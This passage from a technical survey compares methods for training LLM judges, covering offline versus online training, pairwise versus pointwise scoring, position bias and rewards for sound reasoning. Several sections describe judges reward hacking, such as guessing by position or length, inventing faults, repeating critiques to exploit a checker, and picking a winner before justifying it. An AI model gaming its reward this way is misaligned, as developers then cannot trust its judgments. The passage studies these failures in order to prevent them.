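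**Bias towards one verdict.** If the first answer is better in 60% of the training comparisons, a judge that always picks it earns an average reward of 0.2 without comparing the answers. Balancing the labels removes this incentive, but GRPO has difficulty correcting a judge that is already biased. If all the rollouts in a group pick the first answer, they all earn the same reward, and the group provides no training signal. To detect the bias, a developer can log how often the judge picks the first answer, and its accuracy when the better answer comes first and when it comes second. A biased judge will be far more accurate in one case than in the other. Presenting every comparison in both orders gives the clearest check.

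A judge can also collapse in a single subject, as DeepSeek-GRM did when the KL penalty was too weak. Gains in other subjects can hide this failure in the overall average, so the developer should record accuracy by subject.

**Shortcuts learned from hints.** Shortcuts learned from hints are harder to see, because every hinted trace in the cold start ends in the right verdict. The judge learns to imitate the traces, so its supervised loss falls as expected, but its accuracy lags behind on new comparisons, where it has no hint. Another sign is that critiques of mathematics or code in the traces become short and general, and no longer contain a calculation or name a specific error. RM-R1's format makes this easier to check because its judge writes its own solution before comparing the answers. On problems with a known result, a program can test that solution separately from the verdict.

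Online training removes the hint, so a judge that relies on shortcuts will lose reward on comparisons it cannot guess. It will still guess many others correctly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that even with strong models, 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques.

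## Choosing between offline and online training, and between pairs and single answers

A developer can use the same labelled comparisons for offline or online training. Online training is now more common. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with a reward for the right verdict the dominant method for pairwise judges. Offline training remains an option on limited hardware. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes supervised training followed by DPO on four GPUs, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

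The developer also has to decide whether the judge will compare two answers (pairwise) or score one at a time (pointwise). The J1 family of judges, from 2025, provides evidence on both this choice and the choice between offline and online training. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues trained pairwise J1 judges online on the 22,000 synthetic pairs that Saha and colleagues had used offline for EvalPlanner. They then trained pointwise judges on the same pairs.

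### How J1 rewards a pairwise judge

Whitehouse and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using GRPO without a cold start. Both orders of each comparison appeared in the same batch, and the judge generated five judgments for each order. The length of its traces settled at about 500 tokens. In them, the judge typically set out criteria, worked out a reference answer and compared both answers with it.

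Whitehouse and colleagues tested the usual verdict reward of 1 or 0 and a stricter consistency reward, which the judge receives only if it picks the better answer in both orders of the pair.

Suppose a judge is right about one comparison 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. Its verdict reward averages 0.6 across the two orders. If each judgment is matched with an independent one in the other order, its consistency reward averages 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A judge that is right 60% of the time in either order has the same average verdict reward but an average consistency reward of 0.36, so the consistency reward is higher for the judge that depends less on order. Training with the consistency reward can't improve a judge that always picks the first answer, because its reward is always 0.

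The J1 judges in the next comparison use only the verdict reward, so none of their lead comes from the consistency reward. *MJ1* (2026) later adopted a consistency reward for a multimodal judge.

### J1 compared with EvalPlanner

The table compares the two methods on the same base models.

| Accuracy (%) | 8B untrained | 8B EvalPlanner | 8B J1 | 70B untrained | 70B EvalPlanner | 70B J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
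| PPE | 55.5 | 54.1 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) combines 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers with 12,700 pairs in which one answer is verifiably correct. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style, and FollowBenchEval tests whether it can check several constraints at once. The figures for JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are position-consistent accuracies.

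At 8 billion parameters, J1 scores higher on all five benchmarks. The PPE result is the most informative, because offline training raised RewardBench accuracy by 13.5 points but left the judge slightly worse than the untrained model on PPE, while online training improved accuracy on both. At 70 billion parameters, the methods are much closer. J1 leads by 1.7 points on PPE and trails by 0.5 on RewardBench. Its leads on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are within the margin of error, since those benchmarks have only 350 and 205 pairs.

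Training runs also vary by chance, and one of J1's experiments suggests how much. Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, which should change nothing under GRPO's usual normalization. Yet the 8B judge lost 2.6 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, and gained 2.9 on JudgeBench. Its scores on RewardBench and both halves of PPE moved by at most 0.3 points. The PPE leads are therefore probably real, but a gap of a few points on RM-Bench, FollowBenchEval or JudgeBench may be due to chance.

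Online sampling was only one of the differences between the two methods:

- **Starting point.** EvalPlanner began with supervised training on 5,000 correct judgments, whereas J1 went straight to reinforcement learning.
- **Algorithm.** EvalPlanner used DPO, which did not directly train its planning, whereas J1 used GRPO, which trains the whole trace.
- **Trace format.** EvalPlanner's trace has to begin with a plan, which the judge then carries out. This seems to matter little, because a J1 judge with a similar plan-first prompt averaged 59.0% on PPE, close to the usual 59.8%.
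- **Choice of checkpoint.** Saha and colleagues picked the best version of their judge on 300 held-out synthetic comparisons. Whitehouse and colleagues picked theirs on RewardBench itself, which favours J1 on that benchmark and makes its narrow loss there at 70B more notable.
- **Tuning.** Saha and colleagues developed their settings on 70-billion-parameter models, so the 8B EvalPlanner may not show offline training at its best.

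J1 beats EvalPlanner on PPE, by a wide margin for the small model and a modest one for the large model. Because this compares whole methods, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from sampling fresh judgments.

### Think-J: offline and online versions of one judge

Huang, He and colleagues (2025) kept more things constant in *Think-J*. They gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models a cold start on 707 comparisons, using traces from DeepSeek-R1. Then they trained each model offline or online on the human-labelled HelpSteer2-Preference dataset.

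The online version used GRPO with eight rollouts. For the offline version, Huang and colleagues tried two ways of building DPO pairs. The first sampled right and wrong judgments from the judge itself. The second used another model, the critic, which is told a verdict and writes a trace that argues for it. The critic writes the rejected judgment when the judge is right and the chosen judgment when the judge is wrong, so every comparison yields a pair, including those the judge always gets right or always gets wrong.

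| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Cold start only | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Offline, sampled pairs | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Offline, pairs completed by the critic | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Online | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Online training scored highest for both models, but it beat the better offline version by only 0.9 and 2.0 points. That lead may not come from fresh sampling, because the online runs were set to pass over the data ten times and the offline runs twice. Several rows in the paper's tables also match another row in every category. For instance, the Llama judge's GRPO scores appear again under a different algorithm, so at least one of those entries is probably a copying error. A difference of one or two points in these results is therefore weak grounds for choosing a method.

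The length of the starting traces mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long stretch of reasoning and then a short explanation, and Huang and colleagues normally kept only the explanation. When they kept everything, offline training overtook online training for the Llama judge, 81.4% to 78.7%. This may be because online judgments were limited to 3,072 tokens, so a longer trace was cut off before its verdict. Without any cold start, online training led again, 80.8% to 79.1%.

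### Semi-online training

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, separates the effect of fresh samples from the effect of the algorithm. They trained policies rather than judges, all from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied s, the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. A program checked each math answer against the known result, and a scalar reward model scored the answers to open-ended requests.

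| | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the gain from online training on Math500 and under half on AlpacaEval 2. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates closed the gap in mathematics. DPO with fresh samples also did at least as well as GRPO in most columns, so the weakness of offline DPO came from its old samples rather than its loss.

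Semi-online training is convenient because the model can generate all the samples for the next s updates in parallel. However, at s = 100, training on open-ended requests was too unstable to use. In mathematics, answers could also become extremely short if the reference model π₀ stayed frozen. Updating it together with the sampling model reduced that risk.

The mathematics results are more relevant to judges because a judge's verdict is also right or wrong according to a stored label, and J1's smaller judge started from the same Llama model. EvalPlanner's results are consistent with them, since a second round of DPO on fresh judgments helped more than extra comparisons did. Each of its rounds could run for up to 1,000 updates, so EvalPlanner was probably much closer to offline training than to s = 100. A few more refreshes might have narrowed J1's lead.

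The match is imperfect, however, because lucky guesses are common in pairwise judging but rare in mathematics, so even fresh judgments include right verdicts with poor reasoning. Repeated offline rounds also had mixed results in Think-J. Accuracy over three rounds was 83.2%, 82.5% and 83.2% on HelpSteer2-Preference, but it rose from 77.3% to 78.9% on HH-RLHF, another preference set. The critic wrote half of every pair in those rounds, which may have limited the benefit of refreshing the judge's half.

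The open-ended results are weaker evidence about judges because the scalar reward model favoured long answers, and the policies learned to write them. Labels don't have that bias, so the instability at s = 100 may not appear when a judge trains on them. A developer who can't run sampling and training side by side could try DPO with new judgments every 10 to 100 updates, and use held-out comparisons to test it against a single offline round.

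### Position bias

A pairwise judge can favor an answer because of its position, and neither offline nor online training removes this bias by itself. Suppose a judge compares two explanations of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, one based on air pressure and the other on cold air. If it prefers whichever explanation comes first, even after the order is swapped, its choices don't show which explanation is better.

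Untrained judges often change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs in both orders to three models. The verdicts were inconsistent on 25.3% of the pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama-3-8B. Pan and colleagues note that the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. When a judge supplies rewards, the answers are often this close because they all come from the same policy.

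Online training with verdict rewards can leave a severe position bias in place. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model on pairs of answers that differ in how well they follow instructions. The model scored 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% with them reversed, so it judged at most 29.6% of the pairs correctly in both orders. Testing only the favourable order would have hidden this bias. With a random order, the model's accuracy would be about 53%, barely better than guessing.

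For this reason, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes testing each pair in both orders as standard practice. Position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25% on this measure and 50% on ordinary accuracy.

### Learning scores from pairwise labels

A pointwise judge sees one answer at a time, so answer order can't bias it. J1's pointwise version writes a trace of 300 to 400 tokens and a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. The training data contains no correct scores, so Whitehouse and colleagues had the judge score the two answers in each pair separately, then compared the scores. The judge gets a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scored higher and 0 if not.

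This reward doesn't show which of the two scores was wrong. If the judge gives the air-pressure explanation 7 and the cold-air explanation 8, both judgments earn 0, although the 7 may have been sensible. *IRPM* reduces the problem by comparing each score with the other answer's average. Suppose four judgments of the preferred answer give 8, 7, 9 and 6, averaging 7.5, and four of the rejected answer give 5, 8, 4 and 7, averaging 6. The preferred answer's score of 6 is not above the rejected answer's average of 6, and the rejected answer's score of 8 is not below the preferred answer's average of 7.5, so these two judgments get −1 and the other six get +1. GRPO then computes the advantages separately for each answer. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison.

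Two attempts to give a larger reward for a wider gap between the scores failed. In *IRPM*, a reward that grew smoothly with the gap pushed the scores to the ends of the scale until training collapsed. When Huang and colleagues based a reward on the gap between two scores, their judge also drifted to extreme scores such as 0 and 100, and RewardBench accuracy fell by about three points for both models. A reward that checks only which score is higher avoids this incentive, because widening the gap does not increase the reward.

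Weak preferences can also hurt training. Annotators rated the strength of each preference in the data for *IRPM*, and leaving out the slight ones raised the 8B judge's average on two benchmarks from 70.7% to 72.9%. This may be because a slight difference is visible only when the two answers are side by side.

### Flipped verdicts and tied scores

Pointwise judges avoid position bias, but they can give both answers the same score. The table shows how often each problem occurs on PPE Correctness, the part of PPE with verifiably correct answers. "Undecided" means a flipped verdict for a pairwise judge and a tie for a pointwise one. The last column shows the remainder.

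| Judge | Right (%) | Undecided (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 | 25.7 |
| 8B pairwise, verdict reward | 39.1 | 36.8 | 24.1 |
| 8B pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 36.8 |
| 70B pairwise, verdict reward | 61.2 | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 21.3 |

The consistency reward made the 8B pairwise judge less dependent on the order of the answers but hardly changed its ordinary accuracy. The pointwise judge still led by almost ten points on PPE Correctness, 53.8% to 43.9%. At 70B, its lead narrowed to 3.8 points, and the two judges tied at 60.0% on JudgeBench. The 70B pairwise judge was trained without the consistency reward, so adding it might narrow the remaining PPE Correctness gap.

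Position-consistent accuracy counts every undecided pair as an error, which penalizes the pairwise judge more because it leaves more pairs undecided. However, a judge that flips is right in one of the two orders, and a developer can break a tie at random. If half of the undecided pairs count as correct, the 8B judges are level, at 58.3% for pairwise and 58.5% for pointwise, and both 70B judges are at about 72%. The pointwise judge scores higher on position-consistent accuracy because it decides more pairs, but it gets many of the additional ones wrong. Among the pairs that the 70B judges decided, the pairwise judge was right on 78% and the pointwise judge on 75%, though the pairwise judge may have left more of the hard ones undecided. The pairwise judge's higher accuracy on decided pairs makes it attractive for filtering training data, where a developer can discard any pair with a flipped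 verdict.

Ties were a bigger problem on the human-preference part of PPE, where the 70B pointwise judge reached only 50.6% with one score per answer, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise judge. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the pointwise result to 65.1%, so most of the shortfall probably came from ties and noise in single scores. With 32 samples, the two kinds of judge were nearly equal on PPE as a whole, at 70.0% for pointwise and 70.4% for pairwise. Far fewer samples can remove most ties. In *IRPM*, the share of ties fell from 8.2% with one score to 2.3% with two and 0.47% with eight.

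*IRPM* also compares judges built on another base model, Qwen3-32B, and trained on the same 21,000 human-labelled pairs. The pairwise judge averaged 77.7% over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the pointwise judge 77.1% and a scalar model 71.6%. The pairwise judge scored higher on RM-Bench (84.3% vs. 79.6%), and the pointwise judge scored higher on JudgeBench (74.6% vs. 71.1%).

A scalar model also scores one answer at a time, and it sometimes does better than a pointwise judge. Jian and colleagues trained both kinds from Qwen3-8B on the same data. The scalar model scored 86.3% on RewardBench, against 84.3% for the pointwise judge, but 70.3% on RM-Bench, against the judge's 78.7%.

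Since accuracy is so similar, developers can choose between pairs and single answers based on how they will use the judge. A pairwise judge can't assess a single answer, and it needs many more calls than a pointwise (single-answer) judge to rank a large group. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a policy took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one. Developers can also train one judge for both tasks. Whitehouse and colleagues did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and their 2026 conference poster for *J1* reports that the combined judge outperformed judges trained on either task alone.

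### Conditions that favour each option

| Option | Condition that favours it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Only a few GPUs are available | *Judging the Justification*: supervised training and DPO on four GPUs |
| Offline | The cold start uses long, unshortened traces | Huang and colleagues: 81.4% offline, 78.7% online on RewardBench |
| Semi-online | Sampling has to run in large parallel batches | *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*: 58.9% at s = 100, 58.7% fully online on Math500, for policies |
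| Online | The judge is small and will face unfamiliar comparisons | *J1*: 59.8% on PPE at 8B, against 54.1% for EvalPlanner |
| Offline or online | The judge is large and its task resembles RewardBench | *J1*: 93.3% at 70B, against 93.8% for EvalPlanner |
| Pairwise | The judge must predict human preferences from one judgment | *J1*: 66.3% pairwise, 50.6% pointwise at 70B |
| Pairwise, both orders | The developer can discard undecided pairs | *J1*: 78% of decided pairs right, against 75% for pointwise at 70B |
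| Pointwise | The judge is small and order must not affect the result | *J1*: 53.8% right, against 43.9% for the best pairwise version at 8B |
| Pointwise | The judge will score many answers per question | *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*: policy training about six times faster than with a pairwise judge |
| Pointwise with voting | The developer can afford several scores per answer | *IRPM*: ties fall from 8.2% to 0.47% with eight scores |
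| Both in one judge | The judge has to compare pairs and score single answers | *J1*: the combined judge outperformed judges trained on one task |

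## Rewarding sound reasons as well as right verdicts

Rewarding only the verdict also reinforces lucky guesses, and in pairwise judging half of all guesses are right. Suppose a judge finds the real difference between two answers in half of its comparisons and guesses in the other half. It is right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts are luck. If it must be right in both orders to get the reward, as with J1's consistency reward, and it guesses independently in each order, its guesses succeed only a quarter of the time and the lucky share drops to a fifth. But this doesn't prevent shortcuts, since a judge that always picks the longer answer picks it in both orders and gets the full reward whenever the longer answer is better.

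*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often right verdicts come with flawed critiques. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explain their preferences in writing. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. This mismatch was rare in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number.

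A model's accuracy does not show whether its reasons are sound. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model with Qwen3-14B, a general model. On HelpSteer3 they were right almost equally often (74.7% and 74.1%), but 59% of the Reward Reasoning Model's right verdicts missed the reason that decided the comparison, against 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse even as its verdicts improve. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy rose to 75.5%, but the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while consistency with human-derived evaluations fell from 30.2% to 27.4%. However, the reasons given by Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge hardly changed.

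### Matching a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a judge's reasons match those of human annotators. For 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, GPT-5 split the annotators' explanations into three to seven separate points each and dropped vague remarks. The judge being tested lists five reasons, and another language model matches them to the human points, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a broad remark can't get credit for several. The judge's rationale consistency is the average share of human points it recovers.

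In one comparison, a user asks for advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred the second answer and gave four reasons, including that the first answer exceeds the limit and never names the app. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3's explanation included a length check, mentioned the missing name and matched three of the annotators' four reasons. o3-mini's explanation matched none of them and instead cited the second answer's emoji and its heading, which promised ads under 100 characters, without checking their length.

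The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, despite similar accuracy. The scores barely changed when a different model did the matching. The ranking also mostly held on creative writing with other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

For training, Wang and colleagues multiply the usual verdict reward, 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons called average precision:

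R = R_verdict × (1/H) · Σₖ P(k) · mₖ

H is the number of human points, mₖ is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and P(k) is the share of its first k reasons that match. With four human points, a judge whose first three reasons match scores 0.75. If its third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it scores 0.36, so a judge does better by putting the important reasons first. The verdict reward is still necessary because, when Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

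This reward also gives GRPO a training signal when every rollout in a group reaches the right answer, because the rollouts can still differ in their reasons.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with each reward and kept everything else the same.

| Accuracy (%) | 14B, verdict only | 14B, verdict and reasons | 30B, verdict only | 30B, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
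| JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

JudgeBench is small, but both models gained more than six points on it. Verdict-only training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, the combined reward mainly served to prevent a decline. The score was 0.24 before training, 0.17 after verdict-only training and 0.25 with the combined reward. The share of reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell almost to zero with the combined reward.

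After 90 updates, a policy trained with the better judge scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, respectively, a difference within the margin of error.

### Turning human critiques into a reward

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* first tested ways to check critiques automatically, using 49 hand-labelled examples. When the models assessed critiques directly, GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels on 49% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73%. When they instead compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 86% and 92%. With 49 examples, these figures have a margin of error of about ten points, but the improvement from using a human critique is large.

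The training reward uses GPT-5 mini for this comparison and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the judge's main points that match the human ones, and recall is the share of the human points that the judge found:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A right verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5. A wrong verdict earns no bonus, whatever the critique contains. Recall alone did not work as a reward, because the judge learned to list more and more points. Even with F1, long training runs produced judges that kept repeating the same critique, so GPT-5 mini is now prompted to check for repetition first.

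Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. In a smaller test, giving the bonus only on those pairs worked worse than never giving it, probably because similar judgments received different rewards depending on the dataset. To address this, a scalar model called MetaRM predicts the total reward from the question, both answers and the judge's critique. It is trained on the pairs with human critiques. On the other pairs, a right verdict receives a reward of 1, or MetaRM's prediction if that is higher.

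A fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate as the judge's writing changes, so every training step first updates it on new judgments of pairs that have human critiques. With critiques for only half of HelpSteer3, this online version did about as well as training with all the critiques.

The reward for critiques raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.) A policy trained with this judge beat one trained with a verdict-only judge in 52.3% of comparisons and lost in 39.4%. Its lead was 17 and 23 points with two of the four models used to judge the comparisons, and under 6 points with the other two.

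Lai and colleagues use a stricter rule. A judgment earns 1 if the verdict is right and the trace contains the deciding reason from a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, this cut the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons to 29.2%, and the policy's average benchmark score rose from 59.4 with the verdict-only judge to 61.7. Across their judges, policy quality correlated weakly with verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 (0.37) and strongly with the share of judgments with both the right verdict and the right reason (0.95). These correlations rest on only a handful of judges, some of them trained on nearly the same measure.

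### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

A checker can also work without a human critique, by testing whether the faults that a judge names exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical proofs. Its verifier, a pointwise judge, reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the reward was 1 minus the gap between the verifier's score and the expert score.

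This leaves a loophole. If the expert's score is 0, a verifier that answers 0 earns the full reward even when it has invented every fault on its list. So experts also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these quality scores, and made its output a factor in the reward:

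R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

An analysis that gives the right score but invents faults can now earn a reward of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The meta-verifier learned from expert labels, unlike the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding, which used no labels. Average analysis quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose output the verifier had trained on, so independent experts might have found a smaller gain.

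Checking a fault is easier than finding one, because the analysis already points to the step in question. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault m times, and an analysis stands if most checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
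4. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or leave the dataset.

If a single analysis by the verifier misses a subtle error 80% of the time, eight analyses will all miss it only 17% of the time. These automatic labels replaced expert ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. But if the verifier never detects an error, the flawed proof enters the training data with a score of 1.

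### Valid reasons that people did not give

Most faults in a proof are matters of fact, but one essay can be better than another for many reasons, and annotators write down only some of them. A reward for matching human reasons can therefore penalize a judge for giving a good reason that the annotators left out.

The training reward can penalize a judge for giving a relevant extra reason, as one of Wang and colleagues' examples shows. A user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. An annotator remarked that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but this remark was lost when the comments were converted into points. When GPT-5 judged the two answers, its first, third and fourth reasons covered all three human points, but its second reason mentioned Douglas Hurd and so matched none of them. Under the training reward, this list would earn 0.81 instead of 1.

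The bonus for critiques has a similar weakness. If the human critique names a fatal error, that error is the only human point that counts. A judge that finds it and adds two other main points has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3, so its F1 is exactly 0.5, just too low to earn the bonus.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge the objection but think it matters little in practice, because strong models nearly always give the reference reason. On HelpSteer3, only 11.7% of the right verdicts from GPT-5 with reasoning lacked that reason. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro was 5.6%, but it had also written the references and checked the answers. Wang and colleagues found that the best models recover only about 40% of the human points, but they counted every point that up to three annotators made between them, whereas Lai and colleagues checked for the deciding reason. A single annotator would probably miss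 some of those points too. Strong judges seem to agree with people more about what decides a comparison than about what else is worth mentioning, so rewarding the deciding reason should penalize fewer valid judgments than rewarding the whole list of points.

*EnGRICH* (2026) distinguishes points made by humans that the judge missed from those it contradicted. The judge then revises its critique using this diagnosis, without being shown the right verdict. The distinction is useful because an omission may be harmless, while a contradiction usually means that either the judge or the human is wrong.

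*Judging the Justification* scores a trace without reference reasons, by checking whether the answers support its claims, whether it covers the important differences and whether the claims justify the verdict. When all the sampled judgments of a comparison are right, it pairs the best- and worst-reasoned ones for DPO. Adding about 3,000 such pairs raised position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 39.1% to 42.6%. It also raised a measure of agreement with human reasons from 0.22 to 0.26, although the judge never trained on human reasons. Sound reasons and human reasons evidently overlap, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

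### When the checker is wrong

All of these methods rely on a model to check the reasons, and that model makes mistakes. GPT-5 mini judged 42 of the 49 hand-labelled critiques correctly, an error rate of about 14%. If 30% of a judge's right verdicts have unsound reasons and a checker errs at random at that rate, it would still remove most of the unsound judgments, leaving them as only 6.5% of those it accepts.

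The checker also rejects 14% of sound critiques, and the effect of these errors depends on the reward rule. If sound critiques earn a bonus, a right verdict whose critique is wrongly rejected still earns 1. Under Lai and colleagues' rule, it earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict. The bonus is therefore the better choice for a developer with a weak checker.

The checker's errors stop being random once a judge trains on its decisions, as the repeated critiques showed. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* removes the reward for one kind of exploitation, in which the judge chooses a winner first and then awards it every criterion. A small model, frozen during the judge's training, is given both answers and a single criterion from the judge's trace, but not the final verdict. The judge is rewarded when its decision on that criterion matches the small model's. Accuracy on individual criteria,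 measured against evaluations derived from human feedback, was 65.8%, compared with 54.3% after verdict-only training.

Even a perfect checker could not show that the written reasons produced the verdict, because a judge could choose an answer by its length and write sound reasons afterwards. *Judging the Justification* ran a related test by editing an answer to change an important point. After training, the Llama judge updated its assessment of that point in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. Its reasons therefore depend on what the answers contain, but its verdict could still be based on something else, such as length.

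### Labels and calls

| Method | Labels or references beyond the verdict | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Human reasons for every comparison | One per rollout, to match reasons |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Human critiques for 22% of comparisons | One per rollout with a human critique; one MetaRM pass for each of the others |
| Lai and colleagues | A reference explanation per comparison, written by Gemini 3 Pro | One per rollout, to a 120-billion-parameter checker |
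| Shao and colleagues | Expert scores for a set of analyses | One per rollout, to the meta-verifier |
| *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* | Model-written criteria and judgments | One per criterion in each rollout |
| *Judging the Justification* | None from people | Several per stored judgment, all before training |

Each update in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used 256 comparisons with eight rollouts each, or 2,048 judgments. About 450 of these had a human critique to compare with, which meant roughly 540,000 calls to GPT-5 mini over 1,200 updates. Because these calls ran while the judge was still generating other rollouts, a training step took only 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge (196 seconds instead of 156) and 17% longer for the 32-billion one. The judge does not need these checks after training.

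Human-written reasons are harder to collect than labels. Wang and colleagues argue that collecting them adds little work, since asking annotators for reasons is already good practice. That practice helps with new datasets, but most existing ones contain only labels. A developer who has only labels can start with model-written reference reasons or with reference-free scoring.

### Where judge benchmarks stand in 2026

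The table gives published scores for some of the stronger open judges, with a scalar model for comparison.

| Judge | Parameters | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30B | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 14B | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1, from a reasoning model | 32B | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| Skywork-Reward (scalar) | 27B | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| *Judging the Justification* | 8B | 76.2 | 52.0, both orders |
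| *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* | 8B | 75.7 | – |
| J1 | 8B | 73.4 | 42.0, both orders |

The larger judges lead mainly on mathematics and code. On RM-Bench's mathematics comparisons, Wang and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter judge scored 95.5%, while the 8-billion-parameter judge from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* scored 73.4%. On chat, they scored 74.9% and 71.2%. Size may explain the larger gap in mathematics, but the larger judge could also write up to 12,000 tokens per judgment during training, compared with 2,048 for the smaller one.

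Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter judge called RewardAnything at 83.1% on RM-Bench, while *Judging the Justification* lists it at 71.7%. That gap is larger than any gain on RM-Bench from rewarding reasons. GPT-5 scored 92.6% on RewardBench 2 in Lai and colleagues' tests and 83.4% in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Lai and colleagues split each question's one good answer and three bad ones into three pairs, and choosing the better answer in a pair is easier than finding the best of four.

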